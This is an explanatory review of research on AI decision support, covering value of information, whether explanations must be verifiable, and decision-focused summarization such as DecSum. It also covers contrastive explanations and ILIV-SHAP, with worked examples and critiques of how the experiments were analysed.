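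EVRI assumes an expert user. For trainees, Horvitz and Barry proposed another measure, the expected value of displayed information, which replaces the best action with the probabilities of what the user would do. To build the behaviour model this requires, they asked experienced trainers to remove from the full diagnostic model the distinctions a trainee would not know about. The trainers found this easier than predicting trainees' actions directly, but it still took considerable work. The real-time displays used EVRI because only experts made decisions during a flight.

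Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic about Vista, but enthusiasm doesn't show whether their decisions improved. They also had no good data on how much delay or confusion each extra reading causes, and looked to psychologists to provide it. Without such data, a formula like theirs has to use a guess for the delay and confusion, and the choice between showing three items and five may depend on that guess.

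### Changing a decision and improving it

Information must change a decision to improve it, but not every change is an improvement. Signal B changes the physician's action for 25% of patients. In 20% of all patients, the biopsy finds a disease that the physician would have missed. In the other 5%, a healthy patient has a needless biopsy. Compared with doing nothing, each disease found adds 0.5 and each needless biopsy subtracts 0.5, so the average net gain per patient is 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.075.

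Suppose an explanation convinces the physician to biopsy everyone. This changes the decision for every patient but lowers expected utility from 0.5 to 0.3. A researcher who counted only how often decisions changed would rate this explanation four times as high as B.

One also has to decide whether to judge a decision by its result or by what the person could have known. Fok and Weld distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the person follows the AI when it turns out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the person follows the AI when it can be expected to do better than they would. They imagine two loan applications with the same details and the same AI advice, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under an outcome-graded measure, the lender should have followed the advice for one and rejected it for the other, although the lender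 had no way to tell them apart.

Most experiments measure over-reliance by how individual decisions turn out. Value of information is an expected value, so it fits with judging the decision strategy instead. A physician who orders a biopsy after a positive B has decided well even if the patient turns out to be healthy.

### Information that leaves the choice unchanged

Signal A is worth nothing for the biopsy decision, but a positive result still raises the physician's belief that the patient has the disease from 0.3 to 0.45, which could matter for another decision. Suppose the physician must also decide whether to book an early follow-up visit. The visit has a utility of 0.6 if the patient has the disease and −0.4 if not, and no visit has a utility of 0. The visit is therefore worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 0.4. The physician books it after a positive result, so Signal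 A is worth 0.025 for this decision.

De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, proves that one decision problem gives information a higher value than another, whatever the information is, if and only if the first problem consists of the second plus an independent, parallel decision. Information may therefore seem useless only because someone has defined the decision too narrowly.

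The additional decision can also belong to someone else. A lender that states its reasons for refusing an application has already made its choice, but the applicant can use those reasons to decide whether to appeal, correct an error in the record or apply elsewhere. Similarly, a physician who doesn't order a biopsy may need a finding to justify that choice to the patient, or to a colleague who takes over the case.

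Some reasons for giving an explanation don't depend on any decision. Fok and Weld mention the "right to explanation" associated with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and people may be owed an explanation even if they won't act on it. Such an explanation would have no value in a value-of-information calculation, so that calculation can't be the only test of what to show.

Increasing the reader's confidence is a weaker reason to show a piece of information. Fok and Weld note that explanations can make people more confident in their decisions without making the decisions better. Unwarranted confidence may, for example, lead a physician to skip a useful second opinion they would otherwise have asked for.

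### Does an explanation have to let people check the answer?

Fok and Weld argue that explanations enable complementary performance only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's advice. They compare the helpful cases, in which the AI finds an answer and the person checks it, to NP-complete problems, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it can take a very long time to color the points of a large network with three colors so that no connected points match, but anyone can quickly check a proposed coloring.

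This division of work can help even if the AI is usually wrong. In one of their hypothetical examples, a person identifies images correctly 80% of the time and the AI only 10%, but the AI's explanations let the person recognize every correct answer. The person accepts those answers and works alone on the rest, so the combined accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

Whether people can check an answer depends on the task as well as the explanation. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source can confirm where Albert Einstein was born, but highlighted praise isn't enough to show that a film review is positive. An explanation can also be obviously bad when the answer is right, so a person who notices the problem still has to work out the answer alone. No explanation can verify a prediction about whether someone will commit another crime, because the outcome doesn't exist yet.

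Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree, and expect that highlighting 90% of the path through a maze would still help. They also argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether people can use it to check the answer. In their view, a justification the AI made up afterwards is good enough if it proves the answer.

Guo and colleagues reject the claim that explanations must be verifiable. They argue that this claim is based only on what an explanation directly reveals about the state, and ignores how explanations, predictions and inputs are related. A general statement about a model's accuracy doesn't verify any particular answer, but it might be more useful than a detailed explanation because people can use it to judge when to rely on information that they have and the model lacks.

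The biopsy example supports them. A positive B is worth 0.075 even though it leaves a one in five chance that the patient is healthy and so doesn't let the physician verify anything. The beer-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues also supports them. The AI's answer and a confidence percentage were enough for complementary performance, although nobody can check a review's sentiment with a percentage. Fok and Weld could answer that a percentage isn't an explanation, or that B provides partial verification. But if anything that makes an answer more or less likely counts as partial verification, their claim becomes nearly true by definition.

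The two sides also define success differently. Fok and Weld require complementary performance, while Guo and colleagues count any gain in expected utility.

Guo and colleagues are right that an explanation can help without letting people check the answer. But Fok and Weld's claim is a better-supported guide to which explanations are likely to help, because all five successful experiments they found let people check the answers.

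## How does decision-focused summarization select text?

Decision-focused summarization selects text by its effect on a predictive model, which is used as a proxy for the person who will read the summary. With Hsu and Tan's method, DecSum, the model predicted almost as well from a few sentences as from the full text, but people who read the same sentences did only slightly better than chance.

### A model in place of the reader

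Hsu and Tan wanted a forecasting task that resembled investing but ordinary people could attempt, so they used restaurant reviews from Yelp. The input X is the text of a restaurant's first ten reviews, and the task is to predict y, its average rating after 50 reviews. They trained a model f on 64% of 18,112 restaurants to make this prediction and kept 20% for testing.

The model has to handle texts of very different lengths. It learns from ten reviews at a time, which average 1,621 tokens (words or parts of words), but DecSum also runs it on single sentences. Two simpler models failed on single sentences, with one rating some above 5 stars and the other rating some above 15. Hsu and Tan chose Longformer, a language model designed for long documents, because it gave single sentences sensible ratings.

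### What DecSum optimizes

DecSum scores a candidate summary S with three loss functions, and a lower total is better. The loss for decision faithfulness, which compares the model's predictions from the summary and the full text, is

L_F = log |f(S) − f(X)|

Because of the logarithm, cutting the difference from 0.1 stars to 0.01 lowers the loss as much as cutting it from 1 star to 0.1. DecSum therefore optimizes for more precision than any diner could use. If the model makes a wrong prediction from the full text, the best summary by this measure also leads it to that prediction.

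Faithfulness alone doesn't ensure that the reader learns how much the reviewers disagreed, since a few lukewarm sentences can lead to the same prediction as a mixture of praise and complaints. DecSum therefore also measures decision representativeness. It runs the model on every sentence separately, and compares the spread of predictions in the summary with the spread in the full text:

L_R = log W(predictions for the sentences in S, predictions for the sentences in X)

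W is the Wasserstein distance. Each set of predictions has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its sentences and placed along the rating scale. W is the least work needed to turn one arrangement into the other, where work is the amount of weight times the distance it moves.

Suppose the reviews contain five sentences, with predicted ratings of 1, 3, 4, 4 and 5. Each sentence has a weight of 1/5, and each sentence in a three-sentence summary has a weight of 1/3. To turn the full set into the summary {1, 4, 5}, we move 0.133 of the weight from 3 to 1, the remaining 0.067 from 3 to 4, and 0.133 from 4 to 5. The work is 0.133 × 2 + 0.067 × 1 + 0.133 × 1, or about 0.47.

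| Predicted ratings in the summary | Distance from the full text |
|---|---|
| 1, 4, 5 | 0.47 |
| 3, 4, 4 | 0.67 |
| 4, 4, 5 | 0.93 |

No other choice of three sentences comes closer than {1, 4, 5}. The all-positive summary is the worst because it leaves out both lower ratings.

The last loss penalizes repetition. Software converts each sentence x into a list of numbers s(x) that represents its meaning, and the cosine of the angle between two such lists measures how similar the sentences are. For each sentence in the summary, DecSum finds the most similar other sentence in the summary, and it adds up these similarities:

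L_D = Σ_x max_x′ cos(s(x), s(x′)), where x and x′ are different sentences in S

The total loss is αL_F + βL_R + γL_D, and the main version of DecSum sets all three weights to 1.

### Searching for the sentences

There are about 75 million ways to pick five sentences from a hundred, so DecSum builds the summary one sentence at a time. At each step it tries adding each remaining sentence in turn and keeps the one that gives the lowest total loss. The first step uses only representativeness, because the search could otherwise stall at the single sentence whose prediction is closest to the full text's.

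A greedy search like this can miss the best combination. In the example above, a search for representativeness alone would start with a 4, add the 3 and then the 5. The summary {3, 4, 5} has a distance of 0.6, which is worse than the 0.47 for {1, 4, 5}. DecSum uses beam search to reduce this problem, keeping the four best partial summaries at each step. In the example, {1, 4} is among the best four pairs, so the search finds {1, 4, 5}.

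The faithfulness loss makes the search slow because the model has to process every new combination of sentences. Finding 15 sentences for each of the 3,623 test restaurants took three days with it and less than an hour without it.

### How well the model predicted from the summaries

Hsu and Tan compared DecSum with random sentences and with two ordinary summarizers, PreSumm and BART. Like BERTSum, which comes from the same work, PreSumm picks out key sentences. BART writes a new summary.

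They also built summaries using two methods of explaining the model. One is integrated gradients, a feature attribution method that tracks how the output changes as the input goes gradually from blank to the real text. The other uses attention, the weights with which Longformer combines information from different words. For both, they added up the word scores in each sentence and took the highest-scoring sentences. All the summaries were about 50 tokens long.

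The table gives the mean squared error of the model's prediction from each summary, in squared stars.

| Text given to the model | Error against the full-text prediction | Error against the actual rating |
|---|---|---|
| All ten reviews | 0 | 0.135 |
| Random sentences | 0.356 | 0.475 |
| BART | 0.368 | 0.502 |
| PreSumm | 0.339 | 0.478 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.436 | 0.565 |
| Attention | 0.539 | 0.715 |
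| DecSum, all three losses | 0.0005 | 0.136 |
| Faithfulness and representativeness | 0.0378 | 0.164 |
| Faithfulness and non-redundancy | 0.0002 | 0.135 |
| Representativeness and non-redundancy | 0.162 | 0.283 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.0264 | 0.155 |
| Representativeness only | 0.175 | 0.287 |
| Non-redundancy only | 0.504 | 0.565 |

PreSumm's summaries typically moved the prediction by about 0.6 stars, and DecSum's by about 0.02. This measure favors DecSum, which optimizes for it directly. Error against the actual rating is a fairer test, and there predictions from DecSum's summaries were almost as accurate as predictions from all ten reviews.

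Integrated gradients and attention did worse than selecting sentences at random. They score a word's influence when the rest of the text is present, so a high-scoring sentence can lead to a very different prediction on its own. Several high-scoring sentences may also push the prediction in the same direction. Integrated gradients and attention tended to skip neutral sentences, while PreSumm and BART tended to select positive ones.

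Predictions were slightly more accurate without representativeness, but including it made the summaries cover the range of opinion significantly better. Optimizing faithfulness alone gave less faithful summaries than optimizing faithfulness and non-redundancy together. Hsu and Tan infer that avoiding repetition can support decisions. But a perfect search for faithfulness alone would find summaries at least as faithful, so the difference must come from how DecSum searches and then cuts the summary to length.

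DecSum's summaries were also less grammatical and coherent than the ordinary ones, according to an automatic measure of text quality.

### The test with people

People are bad at telling a future rating of 4.1 from one of 4.2, so Hsu and Tan gave them an easier task. Participants read summaries of two restaurants in the same city, with the same average rating over their first ten reviews, and guessed which would have the higher rating after 50 reviews. By then, the two ratings differed by at least one star. The model chose correctly 76.1% of the time from DecSum's summaries, 76.0% from the full reviews, and 64.4% from PreSumm's summaries.

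Hsu and Tan randomly picked 200 of the 1,028 pairs that met these conditions, with at most 25 per city. Crowdworkers made three guesses about each pair for each of four methods, or 600 guesses per method.

| Summary | Model's accuracy on the same 200 pairs | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DecSum | 85.5% | 54.7% |
| Random sentences | 58.0% | 50.7% |
| PreSumm | 66.0% | 49.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 59.0% | 48.8% |

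DecSum was the only method with which people did significantly better than chance (p = 0.017). This doesn't establish that it beats random sentences, because the result for random sentences is also uncertain. Hsu and Tan don't report a test of that difference, but their percentages are enough for a rough one. The combined accuracy of the two groups is 52.7%, which gives

z = (0.547 − 0.507) / √(0.527 × 0.473 × 2/600) ≈ 1.4

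By the usual standard, z must be at least 1.96 for a difference to be statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for DecSum's advantage runs from about −1.6 to 9.6 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no benefit or a fairly large one. The calculation treats all the guesses as independent, although each worker made ten of them. The same test gives a z of about 1.7 against PreSumm and 2.0 against integrated gradients, but the second result would not be significant after correcting for three comparisons.

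Participants' opinions of the summaries were a poor guide to their accuracy. Sixteen participants who read the integrated-gradients summaries strongly agreed that the summaries helped them decide, compared with twelve who read DecSum's.

### Why the model did so much better than people

With DecSum's summaries, the model's accuracy on the pairs that people judged was 85.5%, 31 percentage points higher than people's. Replacing random sentences with DecSum's raised the model's accuracy by 27.5 points but people's by only 4.

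One likely reason is that the model has learned from thousands of restaurants what a particular remark tends to predict, and the summary doesn't include this knowledge. For a café in Las Vegas, DecSum selected sentences saying that the café was near other food places, that the reviewer would update the review later, and that the area had many places to eat. It chose them because of the prediction they lead to, but a reader can learn almost nothing from them about whether the café is good.

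DecSum also exploits peculiarities of the model. It keeps the selected sentences in their original order from the reviews. When Hsu and Tan put them in the order the algorithm picked them, the model's accuracy on the 200 pairs fell from 85.5% to 75.0%. A person's judgement probably wouldn't depend so much on the order of a few short sentences.

However, people might be unable to forecast restaurant ratings whatever they read, so the summaries may not be entirely at fault. No group read all ten reviews, because participants in pilot studies had found them overwhelming, so we don't know how much accuracy people lost by reading a summary.

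The experiment also had no group that saw the model's prediction. Anyone who followed the model would have been right far more often than the participants were. For this task, a summary is useful only if it helps people add something the model lacks, and the experiment didn't test whether it does.

A model's accuracy with a summary shows whether the summary contains useful information for a reader who already knows what the model knows. Researchers can reasonably use this accuracy to reject bad summaries before testing the rest on people, but it can't replace those tests. They could also train the model on people's decisions, so that it responds to summaries more as people would.

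### How this differs from query-focused summarization

Query-focused summarization selects text relevant to the user's question or topic. A physician could, for example, ask for everything in a record about pancreatic cancer. Hsu and Tan point out that such methods judge relevance from the text alone, so the physician might get every sentence that mentions the pancreas. A model trained on patients' outcomes could learn that smoking is related to the disease, and DecSum would then include the patient's smoking history.

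Language models have narrowed this difference. *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs* (2023) asks a language model whether a note in a patient's electronic health record suggests a risk of a given diagnosis, and if so, why. The answer can mention an earlier illness or procedure that makes the diagnosis more likely. The language model relies on its general training to identify what matters, whereas DecSum's model learns this from recorded outcomes.

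A query-focused method can use a simulated reader too. In *Does This Summary Answer My Question?* (2024), software produces several summaries and ranks them partly by how well a model of the reader can recover the answer from each. Ranking by this alone did worse than choosing at random in most cases, but combining it with the summarizer's own scores helped. The researchers judged the summaries with automatic text measures, so we don't know which summaries would have led to better decisions.

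The document-matching experiment provides better evidence that selected text can help people. Its two successful methods were close to query-focused summarization, where the query was the description that participants had to match to an article. On hard questions, participants who saw highlights from the better of Kim and colleagues' two methods were right 58.6% of the time, compared with 46.6% for those who saw only the software's scores and 36.7% for those who saw BERTSum's highlights. The better method also cut the average time on these questions from 41.7 seconds to 32.9.

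In that task, the description listed everything that mattered. Nobody can write a similar list for a restaurant's future rating, so a model trained on outcomes could find clues that people wouldn't think to ask about. But readers may not recognize those clues in the summary. Smoking history would help a physician mainly because physicians already know its effects.

### Selecting evidence from medical records

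McInerney, Flynn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, combined queries with a trained predictor and tested the result on clinicians. A language model goes through the notes of a patient in intensive care and writes short pieces of evidence about cancer, pneumonia and pulmonary edema, or fluid in the lungs. A second model gives each piece of evidence e a vote v_i(e) for or against each diagnosis i. The predicted risk is

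p_i = σ(b_i + average of v_i(e) over all the evidence)

Here b_i is the log-odds of the diagnosis in the training data, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. The clinician first sees the evidence with the highest average squared vote across the three diagnoses. A piece of evidence with a vote of 2 on one diagnosis and 0 on the others scores 4/3, while one with a vote of 1 on all three scores 1. Squaring favors evidence that strongly affects a single diagnosis, and it gives evidence against a diagnosis the same priority as equally strong evidence for it.

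DecSum searches for a set of sentences that gives the same prediction as the full text. This method instead selects the individual pieces that move the prediction furthest from its starting point, and it does not penalize repetition. The clinicians noticed 21 pieces that nearly duplicated others, and McInerney and colleagues excluded these 21 from the results.

In the test, four clinicians on the research team reviewed 24 cases. For each one, they read the patient's record for about three minutes, estimated how likely each diagnosis was, and then looked at the evidence. They rated 37.8% of the evidence as useful or very useful. The share was 24.2% when the software ranked the evidence by the language model's confidence, and 25.6% when it selected sentences directly from the record.

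The evidence changed a clinician's estimate seven times across all the versions. Twice, the clinician raised the likelihood of a diagnosis that later appeared in the record. The other five changes concerned other conditions, and the clinicians mostly raised those estimates too. McInerney and colleagues argue that catching more true cases matters more here than avoiding false alarms. They may be right, but seven changes are too few to show a benefit, and no comparison group took a second look at the record without the evidence.

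Letting a language model write the evidence also introduced errors. A clinician checked 42 pieces of evidence the model had paraphrased and found that five were at least partly made up. The clinicians had rated three of the five as useful. DecSum avoids this problem by copying sentences from the source.

Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, tested longer summaries of the records of patients with heart failure. Specialists wrote a template of what each summary should include, based on their knowledge of the disease rather than a model's predictions. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients, using either the record alone or the record and a summary. They answered 86.7% of questions correctly and took 9.45 minutes with the summary, compared with 88.1% and 10.30 minutes without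 it. Neither difference was significant.

All eight physicians said they were likely to use the summaries in practice. When they had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions, so the summaries seem to have replaced much of the reading without a large loss of accuracy. But the questions were about facts in the patient's history, and the physicians made no treatment decisions.

### Summaries that language models write

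Researchers can also train a language model to write summaries for a predictor. In *RLPF* (2024), one model summarizes a user's past activity, and a second, fixed model predicts the user's future activity from the summary. The first model receives a reward when the prediction is right. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) uses a similar reward for summaries of a learner's past answers, with a penalty for length. Both methods reward predictions that match what happened, so unlike DecSum, they don't preserve a model's mistakes. But the summaries are still written for a model and may not suit a person.

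A summary that rewords its source can also change the tone. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, used software to classify the sentiment of Amazon reviews and their summaries. Four small or older language models changed the sentiment in 14.5% to 34.5% of cases, most often from positive to neutral. DecSum's representativeness loss could help detect such changes because it compares the range of opinion in the summary with the range in the source.

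Recent human studies of review summaries have mostly measured preferences or persuasion. In *SUMFORU* (2025), three people ranked purchase summaries for ten cases by how useful they seemed, and preferred those from a model trained with reinforcement learning. Participants in *Improving User Experience with Personalized Review Ranking and Summarization* (2026) reported more confidence and less trouble finding information with personalized summaries.

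In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people AI summaries and customer reviews of products such as a camera and a dog leash, and asked how likely they were to buy each product for a friend. The AI summaries changed people's intentions, especially when the summaries were negative or appeared before the reviews. The task had no correct answer, so these changes could have been for better or worse.

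*Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation* (2025) evaluates market commentaries more directly, by the investment decisions that people and AI agents make after reading them.

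## Should the summary follow the person's own judgement or correct it?

A summary should follow the person's judgement in tasks they know well, because this can help them catch the AI's mistakes. It should correct their judgement where the AI has reliable knowledge that they lack. Reasons that match what someone already believes are easy to use but may add nothing. A surprising reason could be something the person overlooked or a mistake by the model.

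### How people select reasons for each other

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research in philosophy and psychology on everyday explanation. One of its examples is a story about a fatal car crash. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but its causal chain has more than 20 events and 30 causes. People explaining the crash would mention only a few of them.

People choose which causes to mention based on the question. Someone who asks why something happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of an alternative, which Miller calls the foil. A good answer names a difference between the two. For example, if a program classifies a picture as a fly and the user asks why it isn't a beetle, the program shouldn't mention the animal's six legs, because beetles also have six legs.

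People also prefer abnormal causes. Faulty seals are a better explanation of the 1986 Challenger explosion than oxygen in the atmosphere, since there is oxygen at every launch. People tend to favor deliberate acts as explanations too. In one experiment about an accident caused by ice on a road, participants rated the ice as a better explanation if someone had sprayed the road on purpose than if the water came from a storm.

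Speakers adapt their explanations to the listener. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to someone else. Participants chose causes they thought the listener didn't know, and gave different explanations to listeners who knew about George than to listeners who knew about the fight.

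This suggests that an AI should tell people what they have missed. But Miller also describes evidence that people more readily accept explanations that fit their existing beliefs, so they may find the most informative reason the hardest to accept.

Adding unimportant reasons can also do harm. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant facts about David made the predictions less extreme in both cases. The effect disappeared when the researchers said they had picked the facts at random, which suggests that people normally assume a speaker has a reason for mentioning something.

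Miller suggests that if a system aims to build trust, simplicity and fit with prior beliefs could matter at least as much as how likely an explanation is to be true. This is bad advice for a system that supports decisions, because people need to distrust it when it is wrong. Lai and colleagues point out that human explainers rarely try to help listeners find flaws in their explanations, so imitating human explanation might not help people catch an AI's errors.

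### Relevance, abnormality and changeability

Lai and colleagues took three possible goals for selecting a model's reasons from this research:

- Relevance favors reasons that the recipient considers important for the task. For someone judging whether a film review is positive, these would be the words that express an opinion.
- Abnormality favors reasons that the recipient would find surprising. An engineer could use them to find out why a model makes mistakes, and a sales analyst could use them to find unknown patterns.
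- Changeability favors reasons that the recipient can do something about. Someone who has been refused a loan can make fewer credit inquiries more easily than they can greatly increase their income.

Selecting by relevance and selecting by abnormality can give opposite results from the same list. Changeability is mostly useful to people affected by a decision, and less so to the person making it.

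### Greying out what the person finds irrelevant

Lai and colleagues built a system for the relevance goal and tested it on film reviews. They trained the AI on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it classified 85.2% of the test reviews correctly. For each new review, LIME picked the ten words that mattered most to the prediction. The display marked them blue if they counted towards a positive prediction and red if towards a negative one.

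The researchers first showed each participant ten other reviews to find out which words that person considers relevant. They chose reviews whose important words also appear in many other reviews. Some participants wrote down the words they would use to judge each review. Others saw the words LIME had picked and said whether they agreed that each was important.

The software then learned to predict the person's opinion of other words. It represents each word as a list of 100 numbers, e, that reflects its meaning, and uses logistic regression to estimate the probability that the person would find the word relevant:

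p = σ(b + w · e)

The software learns b and the weights w from about 100 of the person's answers. Since words with similar meanings have similar lists of numbers, it can also score words the person has never rated. A word's score doesn't depend on context, so "like" gets the same score in "I like it" and "it looks like rain".

The words that people rejected were unreliable training examples. In a positive review, for instance, people tended to reject negative words even though LIME had correctly marked them as negative. The researchers instead drew their examples of irrelevant words at random from the words the person had not selected.

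Finally, the display greys out any LIME words that the person would probably find irrelevant, but keeps them visible so the person can still see that the model used them.

### What greying out achieved

In the first study, 118 crowdworkers judged the same 20 reviews, half of which the AI had got wrong. One group saw the ordinary LIME display. The other two groups each gave input by one of the two methods and then saw displays based on their own answers.

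The selective displays had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.09) or over-reliance (p = 0.06). The group that wrote down its own words had the lowest accuracy and the highest over-reliance. People in this group provided 11.1 different words on average, compared with 51.9 for those who responded to LIME's choices. The group's ten most common words were all positive, and its displays often greyed out useful words such as "best".

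Both groups that gave input found the task more mentally demanding than the control group did, but they also found the AI more useful.

The second study had 161 new participants, none of whom had to give input. The software learned one model of relevance for everyone from the majority opinion of the first study's participants who had responded to LIME's choices. Two of the four groups each judged a random selection of reviews, again with half the AI's predictions wrong.

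| Display, with randomly chosen reviews | Accuracy | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Followed the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LIME | 74.6% | 44.4% | 93.6% |
| Irrelevant words greyed out | 81.8% | 31.5% | 95.1% |

Accuracy rose and over-reliance fell, both significantly. The last column, which follows from the other published figures, shows that people didn't become less willing to accept correct predictions.

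The other two groups judged the 20 reviews from the first study, and greying out again made no significant difference to their accuracy. The researchers think these reviews were unrepresentative, since two of them accounted for a large share of the mistakes in the first study. Randomly selected reviews are a better test, but one positive result with about 40 people per group needs repeating.

The benefit would also be smaller in normal use, because the AI would be wrong less often. If it were right 85.2% of the time and people followed it at the same rates as in the table, accuracy would rise from about 88.0% to 91.2%.

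The accuracy gain can't have come from giving input, because the people who gained hadn't given any. In the first study, participants also rated the AI as more useful and saved a little time, though the time saving was not statistically significant. Lai and colleagues attribute both effects to giving input, since neither appeared in the second study. This is plausible, but they had no group that gave input and then saw the ordinary display, so they could only compare across studies. The extra mental demand also disappeared when participants didn't have to give input.

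Neither study had a group that saw the AI's prediction without any highlighted words. Explanations like these can increase over-reliance, as in the beer-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues, so greying out some of the words may only have undone harm caused by highlighting the others.

Greying out words may have helped by exposing the model's bad reasons. In one positive review that the AI called negative, LIME had marked words such as "this" and "to" as negative, and the better displays greyed them out. Across the reviews the AI got wrong, greying out raised the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. People could follow the remaining colors or notice that much of the model's evidence came from words that don't matter.

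### Answering the choice the person would probably have made

A different approach is to predict the person's answer and explain why the AI's is better. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking people to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional character.

One character, Natalie, is 62 and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI recommends pilates. An ordinary explanation is that pilates suits her fitness, goals and preferences. The contrastive explanation is that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates is better for flexibility.

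Two models make this possible. A kinesiology expert ranked exercises for a series of characters, and the software learned from the rankings how much weight the expert gave to each consideration. It learned a second set of weights from the choices of crowdworkers, and uses these to predict what people would choose. To find the reasons that separate the two exercises, it calculates

Δ = w ∘ g(x, AI's exercise) − w ∘ g(x, person's likely exercise)

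Here g(x, y) is a list of scores for how well exercise y suits character x in intensity, goals and preferences, w lists the expert's weights, and ∘ multiplies entries in matching positions. Positive entries in Δ favor the AI's exercise and negative ones favor the person's. The explanation omits zero entries, and GPT-4 turns the result into prose.

The final sample had 628 crowdworkers. Each answered five questions alone, then 14 under one of five conditions, then five more alone. The simulated AI was right 71.4% of the time, while unaided people in earlier tests were right about 30% of the time.

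| Condition for the 14 questions | Later answers right, without AI | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 43% | 59% |

After adjusting for how well each person did at the start, people learned significantly more from the contrast with the predicted choice than from ordinary explanations (p = 0.02). While they had the AI's help, the two groups did about equally well (56% and 58% of answers right), and both would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

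It is less clear that anticipating the person's choice caused the extra learning. The advantage over a random choice was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), although the researchers note that even a random exercise from the list was often reasonable. If matching the person's choice mattered most, contrasting the AI's answer with their actual choice should have worked best, but people who saw this contrast didn't learn significantly more than those who saw ordinary explanations. They also felt less competent and less free to make their own choices, perhaps because they disliked having the AI criticize a decision they had already made.

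The contrast didn't reduce over-reliance either. When the AI was wrong, people with AI help were right only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people answering the same questions without it. This is partly because of how the researchers designed the AI's mistakes. Each wrong recommendation was the exercise people were most likely to choose by mistake, and the explanation compared it with an even less suitable one, which gave people a reason to make an error they were already likely to make.

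The final questions came immediately after the others, so the study doesn't show whether people remembered what they had learned. The researchers also removed people with very low accuracy from the groups with AI help but not from the group without it, which may exaggerate the benefit of AI help. This doesn't affect the comparison between types of explanation.

People don't always prefer contrastive explanations. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 698 people to rank six styles of explanation for decisions such as a refused loan or a medical diagnosis. One style listed all the causes, while others compared the person with a similar case, with their own past or with someone who got the opposite result. Contrastive explanations were not the most popular or understandable overall, and preferences varied with the person and the situation. The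 rankings are opinions about written scenarios, though, and Buçinca and colleagues found no correlation between how competent participants felt and how much they learned.

### Scoring features by what they add to the person's decision

Both of these systems use a model of what people think or choose. Guo and colleagues start from the decisions people make and how those decisions turn out. Their method, ILIV-SHAP, gives each feature a share of the value that the AI's prediction adds to the person's baseline decision. They proposed it in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (which has also appeared under a title beginning *The Value of Information*).

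Let v be the model's prediction for the present case and D the person's baseline decision. Consider all the cases in which the model predicts v. In these cases, r_v(v′; D) is the average score of an ideal agent who knows D but believes that the prediction is v′, and r_v(∅; D) is the agent's average score with D alone. The instance-level information value, or ILIV, is the difference:

ILIV_v(v′; D) = r_v(v′; D) − r_v(∅; D)

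To divide this value among the features, the software calculates what the model would predict if it knew only some of them. Write I(S) for the ILIV of the prediction from the features in the set S. With m features in total, feature i gets the score

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [I(S ∪ {i}) − I(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. ILIV-SHAP uses the same averaging as ordinary SHAP, but it averages changes in the value of the decision rather than changes in the prediction.

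Suppose a physician has decided against a biopsy, and the model estimates the patient's risk of disease at 0.7 because of a shadow on the radiograph and an old drug. As before, a biopsy is worth the probability of disease and no biopsy is worth 0.5. Assume also that the model's risk scores are accurate for patients whose physicians decide against a biopsy.

| What the model knows | Predicted risk | Ideal agent's action | ILIV |
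|---|---|---|---|
| Neither finding | 0.30 | No biopsy | 0 |
| Shadow only | 0.45 | No biopsy | 0 |
| Drug only | 0.55 | Biopsy | 0.2 |
| Both findings | 0.70 | Biopsy | 0.2 |

A biopsy is worth 0.2 more than doing nothing for these patients, since their true risk is 0.7. SHAP assigns 0.15 to the shadow and 0.25 to the drug, which together make up the rise in risk from 0.3 to 0.7. ILIV-SHAP assigns 0 to the shadow and 0.2 to the drug, because adding the shadow never changes the best action. If the physician had already ordered the biopsy, and the ideal agent would also order it whatever the model predicted, both findings would get 0.

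However, the formula doesn't directly identify what the person has missed, because a feature affects the score only through the model's prediction. If the shadow alone had also raised the risk to 0.55, each finding would get 0.1, even if the physician had studied the shadow carefully and never noticed the drug.

Guo and colleagues' framework can answer that question by treating a feature itself as the new information and measuring how much it would improve on people's decisions. They applied it to videos that might be deepfakes and found that a flickering face would add more to people's judgements than to the AI's, so people were apparently making too little use of it.

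### The house-price experiment

Guo and colleagues tested ILIV-SHAP with 421 crowdworkers. Each estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, without help, then revised the estimates after seeing an AI's predictions.

Everyone saw six facts about each house, but the researchers disguised two of them. They labelled the year of remodelling "Feature X" and the quality of the materials "Feature Y", and changed the scales so that people couldn't interpret the numbers. One AI used all six facts, while the other used only the four that people could understand, so it had less to add. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data to make the two about equally accurate. Their average errors were 14.30% and 14.51%.

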